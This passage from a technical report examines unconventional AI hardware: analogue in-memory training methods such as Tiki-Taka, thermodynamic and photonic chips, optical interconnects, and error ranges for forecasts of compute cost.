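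Every update adds to this pull towards zero, whether it raises or lowers the weight. The pull gets worse relative to the signal late in training, when the updates from different examples mostly cancel. Gokmen and Haensch showed that the effect is like adding an unintended penalty on large weights to the training objective, with no way to switch it off.

Devices also have a minimum step by which they can change a weight, and training often needs smaller changes. Inference avoids both problems because its weights don't change. Engineers also have time to calibrate the chip for one model, whereas in training the weights and signals keep changing.

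### Tiki-Taka and its successors

Gokmen and Haensch's solution is an algorithm called Tiki-Taka. It relies on the fact that a device with uneven steps usually has one conductance at which its up and down steps are equal. Alternating up and down pulses push the device towards this symmetry point. The hardware then copies that conductance to the reference device, so a weight of zero corresponds to the symmetry point.

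The algorithm splits each weight matrix into two grids:

W = γ × A + C,

where γ is a fixed number. Grid A receives the frequent, noisy updates. At intervals the hardware reads part of A and adds a fraction of it to C, which holds most of what the model has learned. Since updates in opposite directions largely cancel, A stays near zero, where its steps are nearly even. C needs far fewer updates, so its uneven steps do less damage.

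In simulations of three kinds of small network, Tiki-Taka worked as well with uneven devices as ordinary training did with ideal ones. It needs a second grid for every matrix, but it keeps the fast updates that change a whole grid at once.

The method depends on setting the reference devices accurately. If a reference is slightly wrong, A settles away from zero and keeps passing a false signal to C. Rasch and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by regularly reversing the sign of the signals, so that a constant error cancels out, and by estimating the reference during training. *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (2024) showed theoretically that ordinary training on uneven devices stops short of the best solution by an amount that more training can't remove, and that Tiki-Taka can eliminate this error under the paper's assumptions. A later variant, residual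 learning, builds on the same idea.

Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Analog Training Scale*, kept the forward and backward passes in analogue but calculated the weight updates digitally, unlike Tiki-Taka, which Gokmen had helped invent. They did this because large numbers often cancel when a computer combines updates from many examples. If one example contributes +10.0 and another −9.9, the correct total is 0.1, and a 1% error in either number is about as large as that total.

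Their method adds each update to a digital buffer and sends a pulse to the device only when the buffer holds at least one full step. If a step is 1 and each update is 0.3, the buffer reaches 1.2 after four updates. The hardware then sends one pulse and keeps the remaining 0.2 in the buffer. It doesn't check whether the device moved by the right amount, because the next forward pass uses the actual weight and training can correct some of the error.

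### How much the largest simulation could save

Wu and colleagues used this method to train language models of 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters from scratch. They simulated the grids using measurements from electrochemical memory, which changes its conductance by moving ions. Most earlier studies of analogue training had used at most a few million parameters. Experiments on real hardware have been smaller still. In 2015, Burr and colleagues published a well-known experiment that used 165,000 phase-change synapses.

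The simulated analogue models improved with size almost as fast as digital ones. Loss fell in proportion to N^−0.231 for analogue training and N^−0.238 for digital, where N is the number of parameters. But the analogue models were worse at every size. In a comparison of three of the smaller models, their loss was 4.1%, 6.1% and 7.0% higher, with the largest gap for the largest of the three. Each result in the main experiment comes from a single run, so the small difference between the two exponents may not mean much.

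By a rough calculation from the analogue fit, closing a 7% gap would take a model 1.07^(1/0.231), or 1.34, times as large. Wu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the compute would rise by a factor of 1.34², or about 1.8. The increase could be larger at frontier scale, because part of the loss remains however large the model is.

The digital weight updates also limit the possible gain. They account for two of the six operations per parameter and token, so analogue grids take over only the other four. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast grids would make this arithmetic at most three times as fast. The extra compute reduces this to a gain of about 1.7 times (3 / 1.8), if the grids and converters add nothing to the hourly cost. That equals about 1.3 years of ordinary progress at 49% a year, or two years at 30%.

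The simulation used 16-bit converters for inputs and 9-bit ones for outputs. Wu and colleagues did not model the energy, area and time these would use, but acknowledge that the amounts could be large. They conclude that analogue training can work at this scale, but not that it would be more efficient. More efficient converters or a more accurate way of doing updates in analogue would improve the estimate.

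Fine-tuning may be easier. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) left the original weights of models as large as Llama-3-8B unchanged and trained only small additional matrices. In simulation, their methods improved results under analogue noise. Keeping most weights fixed avoids most of the uneven updates, but the original model still needs to be trained.

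A more radical option is to replace the backward pass. Ulmann and colleagues describe equilibrium propagation, in which a circuit settles into a stable state for a given input. The hardware then nudges the outputs towards the correct answer and lets the circuit settle again. Each weight changes according to the difference in voltage across its own device between the two states. No separate error signal travels back through the network, so the chip needs no converters between layers, and imperfect devices do less harm. But a frontier developer would need evidence that this trains large models as well as the standard method does, and the tests of analogue language models described here all use the standard method.

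### The thousandfold claim from Peking University

The best-known recent claim for an analogue chip concerns solving equations. In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) solved equations with 16 × 16 matrices at 24-bit precision, although each resistive memory device stored only 3 bits. A voltage pulse changes the conductance of such a device by altering its material.

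One analogue method combines a fast, inaccurate solver with a slower, accurate check. To solve 3x = 1, for example, suppose the solver always multiplies by 0.3 instead of 1/3. Its first answer is 0.3. The check calculates 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, an error of 0.1. The solver multiplies this error by 0.3 to get a correction of 0.03, which brings the answer to 0.33. The next round gives 0.333, and each further round adds one correct digit. On the real chips, each round added about 3 bits of precision, and a 4 × 4 problem reached 24 bits in nine rounds. The accurate check splits each number into 3-bit pieces and stores them in separate devices, so higher precision needs more devices and more conversions between analogue and digital signals. The converters dominate the estimated chip area.

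Peking University (2025) carried a news report that future versions could work 1,000 times as fast as top digital processors such as the H100. The paper compares the analogue circuit with a single H100 core, and an H100 has thousands of them. The thousandfold figure is also a best case that assumes larger grids and faster amplifiers than the researchers have built. They projected about 10 times the speed of one core for 128 × 128 matrices, and 3 to 5 times the energy efficiency, using measured circuit speeds and a method for splitting up large problems. The energy figures are more informative because they don't depend on how many cores a GPU has.

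Like ARIA's target for matrix inversion, even those gains would do little for today's training runs, which don't need 24-bit precision either. Zuo and colleagues suggest a use in second-order training, which accounts for how the slope of the loss changes and can need fewer steps.

The main analogue in-memory results compare as follows:

| Work | Analogue hardware | What it did | Where training took place | Largest model |
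|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2023 | Real phase-change chips | Ran finished networks | Ordinary computers | 45 million weights |
| Leroux and colleagues | Simulated gain cells | Ran attention | Ordinary computers | 124 million parameters |
| Büchel and colleagues | Simulated noise from a real chip | Ran adapted language models | GPUs | Over 3 billion parameters |
| Zuo and colleagues | Real resistive-memory chips | Solved matrix equations | No training | No AI model |
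| Wu and colleagues | Simulated electrochemical memory | Trained language models from scratch | Simulation | 123.6 million parameters |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated grids | Fine-tuned language models | Simulation | 8 billion parameters, mostly fixed |

### Chips that use noise

Thermodynamic chips use noise, the natural fluctuations in their circuits, to produce random samples. Some AI methods need such samples from a complicated probability distribution, and digital computers have to calculate each one in many steps.

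Two noisy cells that each flip between 0 and 1 can be connected so that they agree more often than they disagree. In thermal equilibrium, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−E / kT), where E is its energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. If disagreeing states have kT × ln 4 more energy than agreeing ones, each disagreeing state is a quarter as likely as each agreeing one. The states 00 and 11 then occur 40% of the time each, and 01 and 10 occur 10% of the time each. Reading the cells repeatedly gives samples from this distribution. Training such a machine means adjusting the connections until the likely states resemble the data.

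Diffusion models, which make images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, are a natural application. *Thermodynamic AI and the fluctuation frontier* (2023) proposes a machine with one fluctuating variable for each feature of the data. The user sets the starting values, lets the connected variables evolve and measures the result. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) simulated a version of this machine, which turned noise into simple handwritten digits.

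In 2025 the start-up Extropic estimated that its all-transistor design could match GPUs on a simple image benchmark with about 10,000 times less energy. Extropic simulated the image model on ordinary computers and calculated the energy from a model of the proposed circuits, rather than measuring it on a finished chip. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) gives a theoretical energy saving of about ten million times for a related approach.

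Normal Computing, the company behind some of the previous section's advice on testing new chips, has built a small working prototype with eight connected circuits on a printed circuit board. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes using it to sample from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and to do linear algebra. The prototype can invert a matrix by using fluctuations in the circuits. The more tightly a variable is constrained, the less it fluctuates, so measuring the fluctuations gives the inverse of the matrix that describes the constraints.

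This work doesn't yet have much effect on the cost of training language models. These models use random sampling to pick the next token, but nearly all of their computation is matrix multiplication. A thermodynamic chip would need a different kind of model that performed as well as today's. As in the previous section, even a huge energy saving would give only about 10% more operations per dollar unless the hardware also became cheaper.

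### Companies and the case for analogue

Unconventional AI, which the chip entrepreneur Naveen Rao founded in 2025, raised $475 million in its first large funding round that December to develop computers that directly use the physics of their circuits. TetraMem is commercialising analogue memory. Its co-founder Joshua Yang said in USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024) that the company's chip stored 11 bits per device, the most of any known memory technology. The German company anabrid, which employs several of Ulmann's co-authors, sells analogue computers for solving differential equations.

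Developers have good reason to start with inference. Ulmann and colleagues say that running models can account for more than 90% of the energy and cost of machine learning at scale. Büchel and colleagues cite a potential thousandfold gain in energy efficiency over GPUs for mixture-of-experts models, whose many parameters could sit in dense stacks of analogue memory. Analogue chips may also avoid some of the most expensive parts of the supply chain. Zuo's team used a 40-nanometre process and Feng's a 28-nanometre one, both far from the leading edge. A chip that keeps its weights in its own grids would need less high-bandwidth memory, which makes up almost half the production cost of a B200.

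Much of this advantage disappears in training. Wu and colleagues' method stores the weights in analogue devices but needs a digital buffer value for every weight. Adam, the standard training algorithm, stores two more numbers per weight, and the backward pass also needs results saved from the forward pass. All of this requires fast digital memory. Large training runs also use many copies of the model, each working on different data, and no two analogue copies would have exactly the same weights.

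Researchers in the field are cautious about analogue chips. Büchel and colleagues call analogue in-memory computing "rather unsuitable for training", and the 2025 survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* describes training across different kinds of model as an open problem. It also warns that frequent conversion between analogue and digital can reduce the benefit even for inference.

Analogue inference could still make training cheaper by generating the text that reinforcement learning needs. But reinforcement learning keeps changing the model's weights, so the chips would need frequent reprogramming, which is slow and wears them out. Developers could reprogram them less often and accept text from a slightly outdated, noisier version of the model. The remaining saving would then depend on how well the model learned from that text.

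## Photonic chips

Photonic chips do arithmetic with light. They are analogue machines, so noise and converters limit them much as they limit grids of resistors. But sending signals as light avoids the need to charge wires, and beams of different colours can share the same path. Companies have built photonic processors that run small, already-trained models. The largest model that researchers have reported training with the help of light had 1.3 billion parameters, and an ordinary GPU did most of the computation. So far, light has been much more useful for carrying data between ordinary chips than for computing.

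### Multiplying with light

A modulator lets through a chosen fraction of the light that reaches it. If a beam passes through one modulator set to 50% and then another set to 40%, it comes out at 20% of its original brightness, so the pair has multiplied 0.5 by 0.4. A photodetector turns the combined light of several beams into an electric current. To multiply the inputs 0.5 and 0.8 by the weights 0.4 and 0.1 and add the results, a chip sends two beams through two pairs of modulators onto one detector. The detector registers 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 times the brightness of a full beam. For a whole matrix, the chip splits each input beam into one copy per row of weights and gives each row its own detector.

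Many designs apply the weights with interferometers or rings. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. All the light leaves through one exit if the peaks of the two waves coincide, and through the other if peaks meet troughs. A delay of a quarter of a wavelength sends half the light each way. A microring resonator is a tiny loop that catches light of one wavelength, and slightly shifting the wavelength it catches changes how much light it removes.

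Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, write that interferometers are easy to reprogram but bulky, while rings are compact but sensitive to heat. Another approach passes light through patterned layers that bend it in fixed ways. This uses very little energy, but the weights are hard to change.

Even interferometers can be slow to reprogram. In a mesh of them, each weight depends on many settings, which a computer must calculate first. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can take 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 × 12 matrix. In that time, a chip running at 5 gigahertz could multiply by that matrix 7.5 million times. The delay hardly matters for a finished model with fixed weights, but it rules out using the mesh for attention, just as slow rewriting rules out phase-change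 memory.

Negative numbers are another problem, because brightness can't be negative. Many chips split each number into a positive and a negative part and calculate four products instead of one. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this takes two to four times as much hardware and energy.

### What extra colours add

Light of different wavelengths can travel through the same channel without mixing, so one modulator can multiply many numbers at once. Engineers call this wavelength multiplexing. Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026), in *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*, analysed a design whose speed is

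operations per second = 2 × N × S × K × f,

where N is the number of wavelengths, S × K the number of separate paths for the light, and f how many times a second each modulator changes its value. An earlier group used 16 wavelengths and 256 paths at 32 billion changes a second, which gives 262 trillion operations per second. That figure is a projection, since the experiments drove only one weight modulator and one input modulator at a time.

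The number of wavelengths is limited because changing a beam's brightness faster spreads its light over a wider range of colours, so faster channels have to be further apart. For 4-bit precision in the band they studied, Morison and colleagues found that the number of wavelengths multiplied by the number of times each channel changes its value per second can't exceed about 1.06 trillion. With 32 wavelengths, each channel can change its value at most about 33 billion times a second, and with 64, about 17 billion.

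Extra colours also do little for energy efficiency. The best 4-bit design in the model reached 1.4 trillion operations per joule, and any number of colours from about 9 to 64 gave a result within 20% of the best. Better optical amplifiers and lower losses where light enters and leaves the chips would help more. A GB200's peak ratings imply 8.3 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. The comparison is approximate because analogue and digital precision aren't quite equivalent. It favours the photonic design in one respect, since the model covers only the photonic core and its converters, while the GB200's rating covers the whole chip.

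### Why a bigger matrix uses less energy per operation

The number of photons reaching a detector fluctuates randomly. If the average is M, the count typically varies by √M, so 10,000 photons give an error of about 1%. The same 10,000 photons are enough whether the detector adds up 100 products or 10,000, because only the total has to be accurate. Each multiplication and addition therefore needs only 10,000 / d photons when the matrix is d numbers wide. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, confirmed in simulation that language models can benefit from this. On a digital chip, each multiplication uses the same energy however wide the matrix is.

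The electronics around the light use far more energy. Memory supplies each input, a converter and a modulator put it onto a beam, and a detector and another converter read each result. Anderson and colleagues assume that these steps use about one picojoule per bit, with 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs, or 12 picojoules for one input and one output. As in an analogue grid, this energy is shared among d multiply-adds, so the electronics use 12 / d picojoules per multiply-add if the weights stay in place.

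| Matrix width | Photons per multiply-add | Energy of the light, femtojoules | Energy of the electronics, femtojoules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 156 | 0.02 | 190 |
| 128 | 78 | 0.01 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.2 |

A GB200 running at its peak FP8 speed uses about 480 femtojoules per multiply-add (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). By this calculation, a photonic chip's energy advantage is modest for a matrix 64 numbers wide and very large for one 10,000 wide.

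Real chips need much more light than the table suggests. In the designs that Morison and colleagues studied, only 0.5% to 2% of the light remains after fixed losses, before the chip splits it among many paths. Each extra bit of precision takes four times as many photons, and more precise converters also use more energy. In every configuration that Zhu and colleagues tried, converters and modulators used more energy than the lasers or the movement of data.

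### Large components and missing functions

Photonic chips can't easily hold matrices 10,000 numbers wide, because their components are large. A modern electronic chip fits around ten billion transistors into a square centimetre, while optical components have to be roughly as large as the wavelength of light and are usually much larger. Lightelligence's 64 × 64 processor has about 16,000 photonic components, or four for each weight. At that rate, a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix would need 400 million components.

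Developers are trying several ways around this. Microsoft sends light through open space instead of along the surface of a chip, so that it can use a display with millions of pixels as its matrix. Neurophos, an American start-up, is developing much smaller modulators from metamaterials. Q.ANT, a German company, builds its processors from thin-film lithium niobate, which allows fast modulators.

Light is also bad at non-linear functions, the other kind of calculation that neural networks need. A network applies these functions between matrix multiplications, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. Without them, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. But beams of light normally pass through each other unchanged, so one can't easily control another. Most photonic processors therefore turn the light back into electrical signals after every layer, and each conversion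 uses energy. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have built a chip that performs non-linear functions with light, according to Penn Engineering, but it is a separate experiment from the large processors.

### What working processors have achieved

The American company Lightmatter has built the most capable photonic processor for neural networks, with four 128 × 128 photonic cores. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports 65.5 trillion operations per second from 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, which works out to 0.82 trillion operations per joule. The processor uses a 16-bit format that scales numbers in blocks, as NVFP4 does. A GB200 does about 2.1 trillion BF16 operations per joule at its peak, and is 38 times as fast. Some of the difference is due to the older 12-nanometre process used for Lightmatter's control chips.

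The processor's accuracy was more impressive. It ran unmodified versions of ResNet, which classifies images, and BERT, an early language model, as well as a program that plays Atari games. Liu and colleagues report that it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on a standard image test without retraining.

Lightelligence designed its processor, PACE, for optimisation problems in which each step depends on the one before, so that a short delay matters. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2025) reports a delay of only 3 nanoseconds per multiplication and a speed of up to one gigahertz, which implies at most 8.2 trillion operations per second. Liu and colleagues at Lightelligence say that PACE solved such problems about 100 times as fast as commercial GPUs. This speed-up doesn't apply to training, which depends much more on how many operations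 a machine can do at once. Lightelligence's *PACE 2* describes a card the company has since released, with a 128 × 128 matrix and 8-bit output.

Microsoft has built a smaller machine but makes the most ambitious projection. In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) describe how 16 tiny lamps shine through a modulator with 256 weights onto 16 detectors. Analogue circuits apply the non-linear function and feed the result back to the lamps without converting it to digital form, repeating this about every 20 nanoseconds until the numbers settle. The machine recognised handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using models of up to 4,096 weights that it ran in 16 parts.

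Kalinin and colleagues project 500 trillion operations per joule, over 100 times the efficiency of a GPU. They assume a machine with 100 million weights running at 2 gigahertz, which would do 2 × 10⁸ × 2 × 10⁹ = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on an estimated 800 watts. That is 16 million times the speed of the present machine. The design also suits only models that repeat the same calculation until it settles, which today's leading language models don't do.

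Laboratory photonic processors are still small in 2026. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fits in a standard rack unit and connects to PyTorch, the most widely used software for neural networks, but has only nine inputs and three outputs. *LightIN* reports a chip that handles 4 × 4 matrices and uses 1.875 picojoules per multiply-add.

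| Processor | Matrix size | Precision | Speed, trillion operations/s | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit block format | 65.5 | 0.82 |
| Lightelligence PACE | 64 × 64 | 7.6 bits | Up to 8.2 | – |
| Microsoft | 16 × 16 | 9 bits | 0.026 | 500 (projected, for a much larger machine) |
| *LightIN* | 4 × 4 | 6.2 bits | 1.92 | 1.1 |
| Nvidia GB200 | – | 8 bits | About 5,000 | 4.2 |

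These efficiency figures are only roughly comparable, because researchers don't agree on which parts of the machine to count. Simulations that treat every design alike are more favourable to photonics. Zhu and colleagues simulated a design that Zhu had helped invent, with eight small cores. Counting memory, lasers and converters, they found it more energy-efficient than a B200. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* found photonic arrays much faster than small digital ones but only competitive on energy. So a photonic chip might beat digital ones, but none of the working processors in the table does so on measured efficiency.

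### Training with light

Light can also carry out the backward pass of backpropagation, the standard training algorithm. As in an analogue grid, the errors travel backwards through the components that handled the inputs. To find the change for a weight, the chip has to multiply the forward signal by the backward one, which it can do using interference. Suppose the two waves have heights of 3 and 2 at some point. A detector measures brightness, the square of the height, so it reads 9 for the first wave alone and 4 for the second alone. If both waves arrive in step, it reads (3 + 2)² = 25. Subtracting 9 and 4 leaves 12, twice the product of 3 and 2.

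In 2023, Pai, Sun and colleagues used this kind of method to train a three-layer network with four optical channels (*Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks*). At Nokia Bell Labs, Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim (2025) also included the non-linear functions and their slopes on the chip (*Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training*). Their work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

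The errors used in training can be positive or negative, so a training chip has to handle both. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes a photonic chip that does, and that learned a noisy version of XOR, a textbook problem with two inputs. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a chip that can update its weights 60 billion times a second and learned to classify small images. It has only two modulators, so it adds up products one after another and does just 0.12 trillion operations per second.

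A chip can also learn without a backward pass. In 2024, Xue and colleagues published a method that uses the symmetry of light's path to calculate the weight changes from forward passes alone. A simpler method nudges all the weights at random and adjusts them according to whether the result improves. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) used it to fine-tune a simulated network with 1,796 adjustable settings. Testing each setting separately would have taken 3,592 passes per step, whereas nudging them together takes a small fixed number. But each measurement then gives little information about any single weight, which becomes a serious problem in networks with billions of weights. In 2025 the review *Training of Physical Neural Networks* concluded that no method for training such hardware had yet matched ordinary backpropagation at large scale.

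The largest experiments used light for a much narrower task. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used direct feedback alignment, an algorithm that multiplies the error at the output by a fixed matrix of random numbers and sends the result straight to every layer, instead of passing the error back one layer at a time. The network gradually adjusts so that this random feedback becomes useful.

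Light can multiply by a random matrix using very little energy. Tiny mirrors encode the error on a laser beam, a cloudy material scatters the light, and a camera records the pattern. The device handles up to a million inputs and two million outputs 340 times a second, or about 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts. That is more than 50 trillion operations per joule, about 12 times the GB200's peak FP8 efficiency. But the scattering material sets the numbers in the matrix, so the device can't do the forward pass or calculate the weight updates, and a GPU did both.

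With this method, Wang and colleagues trained a language model of 1.07 billion parameters, 330 million of which directly received the optical signals. They also trained a simpler network of 1.3 billion parameters to predict temperatures from climate data, and 1.03 billion of its parameters received the signals. The language model trained on film dialogue, reading only 24 tokens at a time. Training took about 20 hours, while ordinary backpropagation took two, and the model learned more slowly. The text used only about a thousandth of the width the optical device can handle, so the comparison doesn't show the device at its best.

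In a separate speed test with 96 layers, each 3,080 numbers wide, the optical method took 13.09 milliseconds per example and backpropagation took 13.39. Wang and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with larger networks, but it is limited because passing the errors back takes only two of the six operations per parameter and token. Removing all of that work would make the arithmetic at most 1.5 times as fast, and that gain would disappear if random feedback made a model need 50% more training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that on GPUs, direct feedback alignment generally does worse than backpropagation for the same compute.

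### Testing the case for very large optical machines

Anderson and colleagues make the most optimistic argument for photonics. They estimate that an optical machine could run the largest language models of the time with 100 times less energy than Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. The advantage grows with wider models because the optical machine needs less energy per operation, and it would exceed 8,000-fold for models with four quadrillion parameters, about 10,000 times as many as Llama 3 405B. To check that a real model could tolerate the errors of optical hardware, they ran samples of its calculations on optical equipment and simulated the rest.

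The paper's comparison with digital chips is reasonable, because it assumes 300 femtojoules per multiply-add for the A100, which is less than the 480 that a GB200 uses in FP8. Its assumptions about the optical machine are harder to meet. The machine would have to multiply by a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix every 0.1 nanoseconds. Each of Lightmatter's cores, judging by its stated speed, multiplies by a 128 × 128 matrix every 2 nanoseconds, so the proposed machine would be about 120,000 times as fast as one core. It would also have to move about 150 terabytes of data in and out every second, 19 times what a GB200's main memory can supply.

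Running more slowly also raises the energy used per multiplication, because holding the weights in place draws power continuously. Anderson and colleagues assume 5.6 microwatts for each weight. At one multiplication every 0.1 nanoseconds, this adds 0.56 femtojoules to the 1.2 that the electronics use, and the machine is about 170 times as efficient as the A100. At one every 2 nanoseconds, it adds 11 femtojoules, and the machine is 24 times as efficient.

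The estimate is for running finished models, whose weights the machine loads only once. A machine too small to hold the whole model would have to keep loading new weights. Processing 2,000 tokens with one matrix would take 0.2 microseconds, and Zhu and colleagues say that compact optical components take between 10 nanoseconds and 10 microseconds to reprogram. The machine would spend 95% of its time computing with the fastest components, but only 2% with the slowest. A developer could avoid most of the reloading by giving every matrix its own hardware. For Llama 3 405B, that would take about 4,000 of these machines, and the developer would still have to rewrite all their weights after every training step.

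Digital chips will also have improved by the time anyone builds such a machine. Anderson and colleagues cite a tenfold gain in digital efficiency every seven years and suggest that optical hardware might take ten years to develop. Digital efficiency would improve 27-fold in that time, reducing a 100-fold optical advantage to less than fourfold. Anderson and colleagues reply that better memory and converters would help optical machines too, which is a fair point because those parts use most of the energy.

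As calculated earlier, even a 100-fold energy saving would give only about 10% more operations per dollar. Higher speed could reduce costs much more. The proposed machine would do 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, as many as 400 GB200s at their peak. If it cost as much as 100 GB200s and achieved the same utilisation, the chip cost per operation would fall by three-quarters. Nobody can reliably estimate the machine's price yet, but it will matter more to training costs than the energy figures that most photonics papers emphasise.

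### Light between chips

Optical links don't need these breakthroughs because they only carry digital data and leave the arithmetic to ordinary chips. Lightmatter now gives priority to optical links. It introduced its processor as a "look-ahead at what may come tomorrow" and said that today's problem was connecting millions of chips. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* says the company showed four racks of production hardware in 2025, including a link that carries 16 wavelengths in both directions.

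Data centres already use light for longer connections. The next step is to replace copper over the short distances inside and between racks, where *Inside optical and the battle for scale* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it is nearing its limits. STMicroelectronics is shipping a photonic chip for such links in volume, with Amazon's cloud business as its main customer, according to *AI is photonics' killer app. Can chipmakers keep up?* (Mereu, 2026). Suppliers told a conference in November 2026 that they could sell more than they were able to make.

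Optical bandwidth is getting cheaper more slowly than computation. An engineer at the optics company Coherent said that the price of optical bandwidth had fallen 60-fold in two decades. That is 23% more bandwidth per dollar each year, compared with 30% to 49% more computation per dollar from AI chips. If training keeps needing the same amount of communication per operation, the network will take up a growing share of the cost.

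The direct saving from cheaper links is limited, because the network between servers makes up 17% of hardware and energy costs. Halving the network's cost would give 9% more operations per dollar (1 / 0.915), and a free network would give 20% more.

Faster links could save more by reducing the time chips spend waiting. Suppose chips wait for data during 20% of a run, and new links halve the wait. The run then takes 90% as long, so the chips can do 11% more operations in the same time. If the new network also cost half as much, a dollar would buy 21% more operations, equal to six to nine months of ordinary progress. If the network instead cost 50% more, the total cost would rise by 8.5%, cancelling most of the gain.

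Mixture-of-experts models could gain more. In the benchmarks given earlier, the GB300 achieved 62% as many FLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3 as on Llama 3.1 405B, partly because of the extra communication. If better links removed that whole difference, training DeepSeek-V3 would be 1.6 times as fast. The real gain would probably be smaller, since some of the difference comes from the smaller matrices in each expert, which faster links wouldn't change.

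Light could also give chips access to more memory. An AI chip has room for only a few stacks of high-bandwidth memory around its edge. Ding and Diep (2025), in *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators*, describe a device from their company, Celestial AI, that combines high-bandwidth memory with cheaper ordinary memory and lets many chips share up to 32 terabytes over optical links. With more memory, developers could split a model into fewer pieces, which would keep the matrices larger and reduce communication. But the device still has to contain the memory, so it would do little to lower costs while memory is scarce.

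## Projecting the cost of compute

A forecast of the price of compute needs a starting price, a yearly rate of improvement and a range of error. The starting price is $74 million, which is what 10²⁶ FLOP cost in 2025 on H100s that a company owned. After five years, that cost falls to about $20 million if price-performance grows 30% a year, or about $10 million if it grows 49% a year. The range of error is harder to estimate, because the scatter of past prices around a fitted line is a poor guide to how far future prices will be from it.

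### Putting error bars on a trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple method on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a constant amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock:

ln(cost next year) = ln(cost this year) + μ + shock.

A fitted trend line treats a bad year as temporary and expects the cost to return to the line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so every forecast starts from the latest cost. The forecaster adds μ once for each year ahead, and the variance of the error after τ years is

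K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and m the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term covers future shocks. The second covers the error in the estimated drift, which is larger for a short record and builds up with every year of the forecast.

Quarterly data don't improve the estimate of the drift from a short record, because that estimate is the average change, which depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. For Epoch AI's series since 2023, this method gives the end-point rate of 40% a year, whereas the fitted line gives 49%.

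To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond went back to each date in their data, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because good years tended to follow good years. They added a parameter θ for this tendency, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors well:

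variance = K² × [(1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²).

Three years of AI chip prices are too few to measure K. But Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost. Growth of 30% a year corresponds to a fall of 0.26, which gives a K of 0.22. They measured a K of 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM.

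If the 30% rate comes from 15 years of data, about the length of the 2006–2021 GPU record, then τ + τ²/m is 6.7 for a five-year forecast. The correction for runs of good years raises this to 11.4, so the standard deviation is 0.22 × √11.4, or 0.74. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, from the central cost divided by 3.4 to the central cost multiplied by 3.4. The table compares this with a forecast from a three-year record, for which K is 0.28.

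| Years ahead | 30% a year, from a 15-year record | 40% a year, from a 3-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $57 million ($39–83 million) | $53 million ($32–88 million) |
| 5 | $20 million ($6–68 million) | $14 million ($1.7–110 million) |
| 10 | $5.4 million ($0.7–39 million) | $2.6 million ($0.06–116 million) |

The formula is only approximate for very short records, so the last column is rough. Still, three years of data are too few to rule out a higher cost in ten years than today. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they used longer records, up to the 16 years they could test properly. That is a good reason to give the long-run rate more weight than the recent one.

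Even the wider ranges may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, and they judged this from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Dropping them makes trends look more dependable than they were. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, although the difference could be chance for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

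### Forecasting from production instead of time

Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, relates cost to experience. Each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost of a unit by the same percentage:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^−w.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated w for 51 technologies. For transistors, w was 0.85, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 44%. It was 0.68 for DRAM (a 38% cut) and 0.38 for solar modules (a 23% cut).

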